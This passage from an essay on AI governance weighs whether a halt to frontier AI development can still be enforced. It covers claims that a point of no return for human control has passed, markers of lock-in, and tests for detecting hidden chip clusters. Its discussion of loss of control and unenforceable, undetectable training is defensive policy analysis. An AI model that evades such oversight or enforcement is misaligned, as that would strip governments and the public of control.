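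The commenter also thinks that influence declines gradually, and that someone as worried as Kokotajlo should place most of the loss in the past. In the commenter's view, some was lost when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo answered that he was measuring from the influence people have now, so the point of no return (PONR) comes when most of that influence is gone. His original post also allowed that the loss might have begun years ago. In 2022 he published a follow-up titled *Replacement for PONR concept*.

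This objection defeats the idea of one universal deadline, but much of the lock-in claim still holds. A halt would still become unachievable if nobody could put strong enough enforcement in place in time. A sensible version of the claim would specify a particular kind of halt, the tools available to enforce it and the time needed to build them, then estimate when each tool would stop being enough. A one-year pause and a ban lasting decades would have different deadlines.

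### Claims that the point has already passed

In July 2026, Stuart Russell described to the Futurology podcast a point at which the time left before people lose control of AI becomes shorter than the time needed to learn how to control it. "Most of the people I talk to say we have already passed that point," he said, as quoted in Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. Passing that point would not necessarily mean that it is too late to stop. As quoted, the claim rests on conversations with unnamed people rather than on a survey or a calculation.

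Even if those people are right, governments may still be able to halt. Suppose that at the current pace people would lose control in five years, but solving the control problem would take 15. The point Russell describes would already have passed. But if governments stopped frontier development for more than ten years while safety research continued at the same speed, there would again be enough time, so passing this point is a reason to halt.

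Russell's other remarks fit this reading. He thinks the heads of AI companies are signalling to governments to step in, because each would stop only if everyone else did. One of them told him that governments probably wouldn't act until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that this was the best case. Even this pessimistic forecast assumes that governments could still act effectively after the disaster.

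Another reader of Alfour's essay wrote that the soft point had clearly already occurred. A further comment mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then brought back for paying users because so many people liked it. Attachment to a model can therefore change a company's plans, but it did not stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

Others who take the danger seriously still think a halt is achievable. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher argues that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. He thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away, which would leave more time to build enforcement tools. Kokotajlo is promoting Plan A, though Lawfare notes that he has already changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt it.

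### Which markers could prove the claim wrong?

Analysts already publish estimates of training costs and the open-weight lag, and independent auditors could measure automated research if companies gave them access. Catch-up time is harder to measure because nobody can observe how long a follower takes to reach a halted leader until a leader halts. Researchers have no agreed definition of political capture or dependence that they could apply consistently in the United States and China.

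Published weights and widely known training methods are the hardest to reverse. Governments can rebuild their independence, customers can arrange backups, and inspectors can get better tools, though any of these could take longer than the time available. A marker that moves slowly and can be reversed is weak evidence of lock-in, even if it is moving in the wrong direction.

The claim would be less plausible if efficiency gains slowed sharply once developers could no longer run large experiments, or if audits showed that AI was doing more of the research without making it much faster. It would also be less plausible if Chinese developers stopped publishing their strongest models, or if Congress passed a binding limit despite the industry's united opposition. Each of these would weaken only one route to lock-in, however, and a single remaining route, such as undetectable training, could still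 make a halt unenforceable.

The hardware marker is the easiest to test directly. The United States and China could each hide clusters of 1,000, 100 and 16 chips on their own territory and let the other's inspectors look for them. If the inspectors reliably found the small clusters, the date when enforcement fails would move years later. If they missed the cluster of 1,000, that date would be much sooner than the draft treaty assumes.
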